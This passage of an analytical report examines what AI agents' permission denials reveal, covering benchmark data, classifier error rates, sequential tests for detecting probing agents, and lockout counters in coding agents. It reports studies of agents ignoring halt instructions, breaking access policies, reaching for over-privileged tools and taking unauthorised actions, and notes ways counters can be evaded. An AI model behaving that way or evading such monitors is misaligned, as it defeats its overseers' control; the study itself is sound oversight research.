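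A log without denials is not very reassuring either. It lowers the probability from 7.9% to about 3.7%. Roughly a third of trials on the impossible tasks had no denials.

The probability before a denial matters as much as the ratio. If three in ten of an organisation's tasks were impossible under its policy, the same ratio of 2.3 would raise the probability that a denied task is impossible to about 50%. An operator who has just tightened a policy without checking it against the agents' work should therefore take a denial more seriously than one whose policy has suited the same work for months.

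These figures are approximate because only 2,051 of the 3,204 trials under the strictest policy had complete logs. Coverage was uneven, and for Grok 4.5 only 213 of 801 trials across all three levels had complete logs. The result seems to change little under other methods. Including the incomplete logs gives 16.3%, and counting trials instead of weighting tasks equally gives 18%.

A more important limitation is that all the tasks come from one benchmark. Nobody chose them to represent an organisation's ordinary work, and the researchers deliberately didn't tailor the list of permitted sites to them. The agents didn't know the policy, and would probably have attempted fewer forbidden actions if they had. The experiment also wasn't designed to include attackers. In a deployment where agents read text from strangers, planted instructions would cause some denials, so a denial would be weaker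 evidence of need.

Davidovich and colleagues also describe their findings as "diagnostic associations, not causes". An association is enough to estimate which group a task belongs to. But someone who grants authority is assuming that the permission will cause the agent to succeed, and a denial doesn't establish that.

Agents' results after a denial are a more direct sign that many denials don't require a grant. In trials with a denial, agents still passed 59.1% of the time on unaffected tasks and 46.7% of the time on affected ones. Given the trial counts, about two in five trials with a denial succeeded under the unchanged policy. Claw Times reports second-hand that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found a safer alternative after more than half of rejections. Granting the missing permission at the first refusal would have given all of these agents authority that they turned out not to need.

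### Why counting denials misleads

Counting many denials can mislead even when one denial is treated as weak evidence. On the Boundary-Bench data, ranking the missing permissions by how often agents ran into them would have produced the wrong order.

Read-only folders made six of the seven impossible tasks impossible, but they accounted for only 158 of the 5,800 denials the researchers logged under the strictest policy. The network accounted for 5,250. A trial that hit the network limit recorded 10.5 network denials on average, compared with 1.4 for administrator privileges and exactly one for read-only folders. Sorting the log by volume would therefore give the false impression that the agents mainly needed more network access.

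Much of the difference comes from how software responds to errors. The researchers estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeated attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same trial. One destination accounted for 86 repeats. Package installers, which download and set up other software, typically retry failed downloads automatically, so one decision by the model may produce ten denials in the log. Errors that looked final, such as a read-only file system, led to no repeats.

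Counting denials by task doesn't reliably show which tasks need more authority. The task with the most denials, 693, was to build a graphics program and install it in a read-only folder, and it has no compliant solution. The task with the second most, break-filter-js-from-html, had 685, and its reference solution works unchanged under the strictest policy. A loop that ranked tasks by denials would treat the two as nearly equal cases for more authority. Seven tasks produced a denial in every trial with a complete log, but only three of them were impossible.

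Recording whether a trial hit a particular limit at all is more informative than counting every denial, because ten automatic retries then count once. Even then, several denials in one session are not independent evidence, which complicates any test that adds them up.

### Need comes in degrees

The calculation so far is unfair to the agents in one respect. It counts a task as needing no extra authority whenever a permitted solution exists, even if researchers had to work to find it. But a solution also has to be acceptable, and the permitted solutions to the 32 affected tasks were often poor.

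Under the strictest policy, success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.59 times its level under the open policy. On the 50 unaffected tasks, success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and the average cost rose to 1.14 times its open-policy level. The two groups had similar success rates before the restrictions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

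Davidovich and colleagues looked more closely at two of the affected tasks, running one agent 100 times on each under the open policy and 100 times under the strictest. On the first task, compiling a compiler, success stayed at 84% but the median cost nearly tripled, an increase that an operator tracking only the success rate would miss. On the second, building image-recognition software, the median cost tripled and success fell from 90% to 29%. The researchers attributed almost all of the extra cost to agents building workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of programming tools from source code.

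A permitted workaround can also be less safe than granting more authority. One task asks for a web server that updates whenever someone sends it new files through Git, the version-control system. The usual solution installs standard system software and creates a user account, which the strictest policy forbids. The researchers' compliant solution runs a home-made login service from the workspace and accepts a user who has no account on the system. A security team might well prefer to allow the standard software, which it knows how to monitor and update.

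If affected tasks also count as needing more authority, the starting probability is 39 in 89, or 44%, and a denial raises it to 75%. A denial is therefore fairly good evidence that a policy has blocked the usual way of doing a task, but poor evidence that it has blocked every way. That is reason enough for a person to look at the task, but granting more authority also requires a judgement that the remaining ways don't exist or are too burdensome. An operator who has reference solutions can replay them, as the researchers did, to learn which tasks a policy affects before any agent runs.

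### When the gate misjudges

Boundary-Bench's gate follows fixed rules, so its denials show little about how a gate can misjudge. A classifier, by contrast, has to judge whether the user wanted an action, and often gets this wrong when the request is ambiguous.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Its benchmark, AmPermBench, places permitted targets next to similar ones that belong to other people or environments. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 93 without consulting its classifier because they were edits to files in the project. The classifier judged the other 160 and blocked 49. Of the blocked actions, 27 went beyond the request and 22 were within it, so 45% of the blocks were false denials. Another AI model did most of the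 labelling, and a human who checked 50 actions agreed with it on 44.

How often the classifier was wrong depended heavily on the type of action. It was wrong 13 times out of 14 when it blocked the restart of a service, but only one time out of seven when it blocked the deletion of stored files. Someone reading the log could not have learned this from the block alone.

Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% for the same feature. This is compatible with the 45% because the two figures have different denominators. Ji and colleagues' 22 errors are 45% of the 49 blocked actions, 31.9% of the 69 permitted actions that the classifier judged, and 19.8% of all 111 permitted actions, including file edits. Anthropic's figure is the share of harmless actions that the system blocked in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. Most of those calls were presumably routine, whereas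 Ji and colleagues designed theirs to be hard to judge.

Someone deciding what to do about a denial needs to know what share of blocked actions were harmless. That share depends on how common dangerous calls are as well as on Anthropic's false positive rate, so most denials can be mistakes even when the rate is very low. In the company's tests, auto mode caught 83% of 52 real actions that went too far. Suppose it catches the same share in general. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls it would block about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, and five out of six denials would be false. If one call in 100 were dangerous, it would block about 83 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, and only a third of denials would be false.

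The same problem affects a figure from Gusto, a company that uses auto mode. About 10% of its sessions include a denial, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure supports neither claim unless someone has checked how many of the denials were correct.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the AmPermBench tasks with newer versions of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's gate blocked 37% of the authorised actions and 46% of the unauthorised ones. Codex's gate blocked 10% and 7%, and Qwen Code's blocked 31% and 20%. The last two gates therefore blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones, although none of the three differences was statistically significant. On these tasks, a denial was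 almost no evidence of whether the user had authorised the action.

The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. Replacing the classifier with a stronger model didn't reduce the number of unauthorised actions that Codex and Qwen Code let through. Adding a sentence to the request that stated its scope did help, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and project. On the same recorded actions, the gates then blocked only 2% to 3% of authorised actions and at least 74% of unauthorised ones, which made a denial more than 20 times as likely for an unauthorised action as for an authorised one.

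Those sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so a real user's description would probably be less complete and help less. Still, the result suggests that the right response to many false denials is to write down what the user meant. This gives the agent no authority beyond what the user intended, and it makes later denials easier to interpret.

When a user is sure a particular denial was wrong, approving a single retry is enough. Codex and Claude Code both offer this, though OpenAI notes that Codex's reviewing agent can still refuse if policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A standing rule needs broader evidence, such as the finding that 13 of 14 blocked restarts were permitted. Ji and colleagues could establish that only because they had specified in advance which targets each request covered.

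## When a run of denials is a warning sign

A denial-driven loop gives an agent more authority after repeated refusals, whereas security teams have mostly treated repeated failures as a reason to give less. An intruder who doesn't know a network has to guess what is on it, and most guesses fail, while people who work there mostly ask for things that exist and that they are allowed to use. Counting failures can therefore help find intruders. But innocent users fail too, so the number of failures that should cause concern depends on how often innocent users fail.

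### Counting failures on a network

Attackers often look for a server to break into by *scanning* a network, which means trying one address after another until something answers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) reviews earlier ways of detecting scans. One early system flagged any outside computer that contacted more than 15 addresses within a set time. An attacker could evade it by scanning more slowly, and it could also flag harmless programs such as web crawlers, which visit many servers to index them. For common services such as the web, Bro, the detection system at the two research laboratories in the study, counted only failed connections. It flagged a computer once the count reached 20 addresses.

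The share of a computer's connections that failed was more revealing than the number of failures. When sorted by share, the computers that nobody had yet classified fell into two groups, one whose connections nearly all succeeded and one whose connections nearly all failed. Sorting them by number showed no clear dividing line.

Tools that draft permissions, such as audit2allow and OpenShell's mapper, work from denials, so they can't account for the share of attempts that were denied. They would treat ten denials among a thousand permitted actions the same as ten denials in twelve attempts.

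### The sequential test

Jung and colleagues turned this observation into a test that reaches a verdict as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For each outside computer there are two hypotheses: it is benign, or it is a scanner. The test keeps a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each time the computer contacts a new address, the test multiplies the ratio by the probability of that outcome for a scanner, divided by its probability for a benign computer. The researchers assumed that a benign computer's contacts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%:

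```
after a success:   ratio × 0.2/0.8  =  ratio × 1/4
after a failure:   ratio × 0.8/0.2  =  ratio × 4

ratio at or above 99:     treat the computer as a scanner
ratio at or below 1/99:   treat it as benign
anything in between:      wait for the next new address
```

The two thresholds come from the error rates the operator will accept. If the upper threshold is 99, each sequence of successes and failures that ends there is at least 99 times as probable from a scanner as from a benign computer. Added together, these sequences make the chance of catching a scanner at least 99 times the chance of a false alarm. So the upper threshold can be no higher than the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. The researchers wanted to catch at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of benign computers, which gives 0.99/0.01, or 99. The same reasoning about missed scanners gives a lower threshold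 of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99.

Three failures in a row raise the ratio to 64, which is too low to end the test, and a fourth raises it to 256, which is high enough. One success cancels one failure, so the test ends when either outnumbers the other by four.

On a day's traffic at the larger laboratory, the test flagged all 122 scanners that Bro had flagged, and it needed about four addresses on average, compared with Bro's 21 or so. It also wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign computers, or 1.2%, which is close to the target. All but four of these were web crawlers and proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic). The overall accuracy figures are less convincing, and the researchers call their own argument "nearly circular". They had labelled many computers as likely scanners because most of their connections failed, which is what the test measures.

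### The same test applied to an agent

For an agent, an attempted action takes the place of a connection and a denial takes the place of a failure. The arithmetic carries over unchanged, but the rates probably don't. Suppose that under a tight policy the gate refuses 60% of the new actions an honest agent submits to it, and 80% of those a probing agent submits. These are assumed rates, chosen to show what happens when the two kinds of agent look alike:

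```
after a denial:             ratio × 0.8/0.6  =  ratio × 4/3
after a permitted action:   ratio × 0.2/0.4  =  ratio × 1/2

15 straight denials:   ratio  =  75
16 straight denials:   ratio  =  99.8
```

So the test needs about 16 straight denials to raise an alarm, whereas four failures were enough on the network. Detection is even harder than this suggests, because a probing agent sometimes succeeds and each permitted action cancels more than two denials. The formula Jung and colleagues use for the average length of the test gives 5.4 contacts for a scanner. With the rates assumed here, it gives about 49 attempts for a probing agent, roughly ten of which would succeed before the alarm.

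A denial is stronger evidence of probing when the policy suits the work better, because an honest agent is refused less often. If 5% of an honest agent's attempts are refused and 50% of a probing agent's are, each denial is ten times as likely for the probing agent, and two in a row are enough to be a warning sign. The number of denials that should raise concern therefore depends on the policy. For example, OpenShell's switch to read-only GitHub settings made a run of denials on GitHub a weaker warning.

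An operator can estimate the denial rate for honest work by watching tasks it trusts. The rate for probing is harder to estimate because confirmed cases are scarce and an agent under an attacker's influence may not behave like one that is merely overeager. The rate for honest work can also change over time. Alsaleh and van Oorschot's *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2011) notes that computers and services come and go on many networks. A benign visitor then fails through no fault of its own, much as an agent does after someone tightens a policy mid-project.

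Another weakness of the original test is that it stops monitoring a computer once it has classified it as benign. This matters for agents because one may correct installation guides for an hour and then read the stranger's planted comment. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) addresses the same problem in office computers that behave well until a worm (a program that spreads by itself) infects them. Its solution amounts to never letting the ratio fall below 1, so earlier successes can't offset later failures. With the network rates, after two successes, it would take six failures in a row to cross the threshold in the original test but only four in this version.

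A test that never clears a computer raises more false alarms, because it will eventually flag every computer it monitors. With the network rates and a threshold of 99, a benign computer would trigger the test about once in every 560 new contacts. Schechter and colleagues expect operators to aim for a false alarm rate well under 1% for this use, because every false alarm interrupts the user and the security staff who must inspect the computer.

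### Why retries don't count

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, for a given kind of computer, each outcome is independent of the ones before. Repeated attempts at the same address aren't independent. If a server is down, the tenth connection fails for the same reason as the first and adds almost no new information. So Jung and colleagues count only *first contacts*. The test keeps a list of the addresses each computer has tried and skips repeats.

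Without that rule, automatic retries like those that filled Boundary-Bench's logs would cause false alarms. A package installer that retried one blocked download 15 times would set off even the cautious version of the test above.

For agents, the nearest equivalent of a first contact is the first attempt at a given operation on a given target, such as a PUT request to one file. Counting only first attempts removes exact repeats, but some of the remaining denials may still share a cause. For example, an installer that can't reach its usual server may try five mirrors, and a policy that blocks them all produces five first contacts. Grouping denials by the rule that caused them would solve this, but it would also hide an agent that tries one repository after another, because the same rule blocks each attempt. A reasonable compromise is to count distinct targets and have someone check, before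 acting on an alarm, whether a single step of the task explains all the denials.

Dependence can also work in the agent's favour. Jung and colleagues note that a scanner that strictly alternates between live and dead addresses never reaches either threshold, and that an attacker could hide a scan among visits to servers known to answer. Similarly, an agent can take any number of permitted actions, such as reading its own files, and counting these as successes would obscure almost any number of denials. The success rate should therefore include only actions that the gate could plausibly have blocked.

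### Why most alarms are false

Like auto mode's blocks, most alarms can be false when misuse is rare, even if the detector is accurate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% who wrongly test positive outnumber the sick. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of ignoring how common the condition is, which is its *base rate*.

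Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions and ten of them involve misuse. A sequential test that meets its 1% targets would give:

```
misuse caught:        10 × 0.99     =    9.9
honest work flagged:  9,990 × 0.01  =   99.9

share of alarms that are real:  9.9 / 109.8  =  9%
```

Nine in ten alarms are false even though the detector works as designed. Raising the threshold would reduce that share, but it would take a longer run of failures or denials to trigger an alarm. For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong at this base rate, the ratio has to reach 999. That takes five straight failures with the network rates, but 25 straight denials with the assumed agent rates.

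Jung and colleagues avoided mostly false alarms only because scanning was so common. At the larger laboratory, the researchers labeled about 83% of the computers that contacted at least four addresses as hostile, so few alarms were false even though the detector flagged 1.2% of the other computers. If only one computer in a thousand had been hostile, about 8% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct.

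Axelsson applies the argument to a small office whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even if the detector never missed an intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real. Based on studies of control rooms in factories and power stations, Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Burglars have long exploited this distrust by testing an alarm during working hours, when guards expect it to go off for no reason.

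Axelsson also mentions that when a detector learns what is normal from past behaviour, an attacker can train it to treat an attack as normal. A loop that drafts permissions from denials has a worse version of this weakness. If the same forbidden request arrives every day, a learning detector merely stops raising the alarm, while the loop may end up allowing the request.

When the base rate is low, one option is to choose responses that don't depend on every alarm being right. Acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. Jung and colleagues had wrongly flagged crawlers and proxies, and for such cases they suggested stricter thresholds or a block that expires automatically.

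### Lockouts for people

Organisations already apply a crude version of this to logins. AC-7, a control in NIST's security catalogue (reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools), requires organisations that follow it to limit consecutive failed logins within a set period. When someone exceeds the limit, the system might lock the account for a time or until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, or notify an administrator. The organisation can define some other action, but none of the listed responses increases anyone's access.

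Automatic lockouts are usually temporary because, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, a lockout can cause a denial of service. Anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out by typing wrong passwords. The limits vary with what the account can do. The US Defense Department's values, as listed by myctrl.tools, allow privileged users three failed logins and then require an administrator to unlock the account. Other users may get ten, and their accounts unlock automatically after 30 minutes.

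Failed logins are easier to interpret than an agent's denials, because the legitimate user is supposed to know the password. Insider-risk programmes, which look for employees misusing access they were given, face a problem closer to that of agents. They commonly treat repeated attempts to open files or systems outside a person's job as a sign of possible misuse. They consider these attempts alongside other signs, such as unusually large downloads or activity at odd hours, because a new employee who hasn't learned where things are may make the same attempts.

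Schuett (2026) argues in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* for viewing agents as insider risks, since they hold legitimate credentials and improvise. The comparison with employees is useful but has limits. An employee who tries to open the wrong folder and is refused will usually remember it next week, so a second attempt is less likely to be an honest mistake. An agent that starts each session without a memory of the last one may repeat the same honest mistake indefinitely. Repetition across sessions is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, unless the agent received a record of the earlier refusal.

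### Pauses for agents

Claude Code's auto mode has a rule that resembles a lockout. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Here, denials reduce the agent's autonomy. According to Anthropic, users cannot change either number, and approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on. OpenAI's Codex has a similar rule for its reviewing agent:

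| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login, privileged US defence account | 3 failures | Locked until an administrator releases it |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | The user approves actions by hand until an approval resumes auto mode |
| Codex, Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn | Codex ends the turn |

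Both coding agents need their second counter because an agent that alternated two denials with one approved action would never reach three denials in a row. It would take at most 15 reviews to reach Codex's limit of ten denials. Codex's second counter measures a rate, while Claude Code's is a total that grows with the length of the session. At Anthropic's reported false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would be blocked twenty times in about 5,000 actions, so a very long session could trigger the pause through false positives alone.

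Three denials in a row are much harder to explain by luck than one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of requests. If denials were independent, any three consecutive requests would all be denied about once in a million times. A run of three therefore almost certainly has a common cause, but we can't tell from the run alone whether that cause is a hostile instruction, an agent that persists after being denied, or a reviewer that lacks a fact about the company's servers.

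Anthropic has given two explanations for the repeated denials that its counters track. In its engineering account of auto mode, it calls the counters a backstop against "a compromised or overeager agent repeatedly pushing" towards something the user wouldn't want. In its current documentation, it mostly attributes repeated blocks to missing context. The pause suits either explanation because it brings in a person who can find out which is true, but granting more authority is appropriate only if missing context caused the blocks.

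The strength of three blocks as evidence of overreach depends on the gate. For three blocks to meet the sequential test's 1% targets, each would have to be about 4.6 times as likely for an overreaching agent as for one that isn't overreaching. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code's gate on ambiguous tasks, three blocks in a row would not even double the odds of overreach. If the task's scope is written down, one or two blocks might be enough. Decoy permissions, which no legitimate task requires, can also make a single attempt stronger evidence of overreach.

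A limit on attempts is useful even if nobody concludes anything about the agent, because each attempt is another chance for the gate to make a mistake. Auto mode's miss rate in Anthropic's test was 17%. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, an agent would succeed at least once within three attempts 43% of the time, and within twenty attempts 98% of the time. The real figures are probably lower because a classifier tends to treat similar requests alike, but an agent that keeps varying its approach makes its attempts closer to independent. Trębacz and colleagues give a related reason for Codex's limit, which is that it makes Codex less likely to find a way to game the reviewer.

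A counter can miss a run of denials if the attempts are split across separate counts. Jung and colleagues treated each network address separately, and said that their test would not detect a scan divided among many computers. A limit per session or per turn has the same gap. Someone who runs fifty short sessions on the same repository should count the distinct refused targets across all of them.

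Systems also shouldn't count events that aren't refusals. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and OpenAI tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. Claude Code likewise doesn't count blocks that occur because a separate safety check rejected the classifier's own request.

### The cost of a mistaken pause

These rules penalize persistence, which hard tasks require. An agent that has only a narrow permitted route will be refused more often than one doing routine edits, so a counter will interrupt difficult but honest work more often. Someone could also trigger the counter on purpose. Jung and colleagues warn that an attacker who forges a source address can get an innocent computer blocked, and one laboratory kept a list of important outside computers that its system must never block. In the same way, a planted comment might stop an agent's work just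 by causing three refused attempts, even if no harmful action gets past the gate.

But a pause is much less disruptive than revoking authority. A paused agent keeps its files, its permissions and its place in the task, and can continue once someone approves. If one alarm in eleven is real, as in the example above, the organisation accepts ten unnecessary interruptions for each case of misuse it catches. Ten short interruptions are worthwhile if the eleventh prevents the deletion of a production database. Revoking access on the same evidence would take it away from ten agents that had done nothing wrong for every one that had misused it, and somebody would then have to restore it.

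I would accept this reply for sessions with an attentive user, but users are often inattentive. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Falling back to manual approval can therefore leave the decision to someone less likely than the classifier to stop a dangerous command. Users may look more carefully when they know that the classifier has just blocked three actions, but the experiment didn't test this.

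The pause doesn't work when nobody is present to make the decision. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that reached either limit. In current versions, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This means a few false denials don't end a legitimate overnight job, but it also removes the cap on attempts in sessions no one is watching. An operator who wants the cap back can have the surrounding software stop the run, save the work and leave the refused actions for someone to read in the morning.

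## What agents do after they are refused

A second or third denial is hard to interpret without knowing how agents usually react to the first. After the proxy refuses to save the corrected installation guide, an agent might report the problem and stop, send the same request again, look for a permitted route, or try a more powerful tool. If the gate refuses that tool too, a denial-driven loop may draft a proposal for authority that the task never required. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions one at a time, and often without a real refusal. In some experiments the agent met only a temporary error, and in others nothing blocked it.

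### Asking an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey a refusal that nothing enforces. The agent was asked to check the free disk space on a server. When it connected, the login still worked, but a notice told it that this was a production system, that AI agents were not allowed, and that it should disconnect and report the notice to its operator.

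Each of five models had 20 runs with the notice. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B mostly produced garbled output and never connected. Without the notice, agents finished the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice explains the withdrawals. These models are old and the samples are small, but the results vary enough between models that an operator shouldn't assume a new model will withdraw.

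An agent that carries on may have been told it has permission. In a smaller test, the prompt also said that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four runs out of five, which Munirathinam considers arguably correct, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. The server's log would look much the same whether an agent had the owner's permission or simply ignored the notice.

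Agents can also overlook a refusal. In another experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were partway through a server health check when an instruction to halt arrived. Neither stopped in any of 40 runs, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. None of the 20 final reports mentioned the instruction when it came at the end of a command's output, while all 20 did when it came as a message in the conversation, though the agents had still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the instruction came in a command's output.

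A proxy's refusal usually reaches the agent through tool output too. The agent is less likely to miss it than Munirathinam's notice because the action fails, but it could still overlook the accompanying explanation, such as OpenShell's instructions for applying for access. Someone who sees an agent repeat a refused request should therefore check whether the model processed the reason before treating the repetition as evidence of need or probing.

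When it matters that an agent stops, the surrounding software has to stop it. Munirathinam also tested a program that ended the run as soon as the halt instruction appeared, and it stopped all 120 runs across six models. Without that program, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs.

### Barriers that stay up

A real denial is more like a web page that stays closed however often the agent tries it. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models requests that depended on such a page, such as a question about an article behind a paywall. Each of 225 requests had three versions: one where the page was open, one where it was blocked but a legitimate copy or another edition existed elsewhere, and one where it was blocked and had no legitimate substitute. The researchers therefore knew which tasks were possible, as Davidovich and colleagues did for Boundary-Bench. *AgentHeal* also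 replayed 180 barriers recorded from real websites.

The agents could take up to 60 steps. Liu and colleagues did not tell them which workarounds were prohibited, because they expected the agents to respect the sites' stated restrictions. Prohibited actions included extracting text hidden behind a paywall and disguising the agent's identity. On the prepared requests, average success fell from 89.4% with the page open to 43.7% with it blocked.

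| Model | Correctly reported a dead end | Broke access policy, prepared requests | Broke access policy, real websites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.0% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.2% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 68.4% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 19.1% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 58.0% | 11.0% | 17.7% |

Most models took more steps when no substitute existed than when one did. Without a substitute, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged over 37 steps, many of them futile retries and exhaustive searches, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed below ten. Yet DeepSeek's rate of policy violations on the prepared requests was exactly average. As with the package installers that filled Boundary-Bench's logs, many of its failed attempts were not aimed at forbidden access. A loop that ranked agents by refused attempts would put DeepSeek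 near the top, mainly because it was slow to give up.

On real websites, its persistence more often ended in a violation. More access helped, but so did added instructions. When Liu and colleagues included the access rules and a reporting checklist in DeepSeek's instructions, its violations on the prepared requests fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. Its success behind barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and it reported dead ends correctly more often.

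Some tasks only work if the agent remains blocked from something. In *RecreationWorld* (Alibaba Group, 2026), an agent gets a running application and has to write its own version, without access to the original's code where the platform allows it to be withheld. A run can last 20 hours, which gives the agent plenty of time to keep trying, and Claude Opus 4.8's runs had a median of about 280 tool calls. The agent also nearly always has something left to fix, since even the best of ten models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.1% and passed all the programmatic tests on only 2.8% of tasks.

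An agent that went looking for the original code would be denied repeatedly, each time for something useful to the task, but granting access would make the exercise pointless. Counting the attempts also wouldn't establish whether any of them succeeded, or whether the agent meant to copy the original or came across a closed folder while exploring.

### Reaching for a more powerful tool

An agent can also respond to a setback by switching to a more privileged tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios, to measure this. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. For a question about someone's calendar, an ordinary tool might read only the calendar, while a more powerful one could also reach their email and files.

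The ordinary tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The benchmark measures how often an agent uses a powerful tool when there is still an ordinary one it hasn't tried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Even the careful models chose powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two.

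General safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using powerful tools they don't need. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the training cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model's record of refusing harmful requests is therefore a poor reason to trust it when it asks for more authority on harmless tasks.

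In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. In their main setting, each ordinary tool failed on its first call and worked on the next. They also ran three small models without any failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the failures and 70.4% with them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 87.7%.

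So most of the time, when these two models tried to use more powerful tools, they were reacting to an error that a second try would have fixed. If a gate had refused those tools, the log would have contained hundreds of requests for administrator-level access that none of the tasks needed.

The main purpose of the experiment was to find out whether agents choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. The researchers added a label to every description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In some runs they also, or instead, told the agent to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level before moving up. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, and its calls went like this:

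```
no label, no instruction:   ordinary tool A fails
                            powerful tool works

labels only:                ordinary tools A, B and C fail
                            powerful tool works

labels and instruction:     ordinary tool A fails
                            ordinary tool A works
```

Over all the scenarios, the same model did as follows:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
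| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the premature choices but mostly just postponed them. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B often tried every alternative once and was still wrong that it needed more authority. This is a problem for any plan to grant authority once an agent has "tried the alternatives", because the agent would look diligent in a log. A useful record would also include why each alternative failed and whether the agent tried it again.

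On the same tasks, with nothing extra in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It finished only 19.9% of scenarios, but used a powerful tool in only 7.9%. Both models had the same needs, yet a loop that relied on their attempts would rate Qwen as needing far more authority. It would get almost no evidence of need from Claude, even though Claude's users were left with unfinished work.

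Tests with simulated tools and scripted errors can't show how often this happens in real work, but Anthropic reports a similar case from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Claude needed a working drive or some other private place to put the file, not permission to publish it.

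### Overstepping when nothing is in the way

Agents sometimes try to exceed their authority without having failed first. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and expands them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account. Agents could technically take such actions in the test environment, but they could also finish the task in an authorised way.

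The study covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of those runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3.

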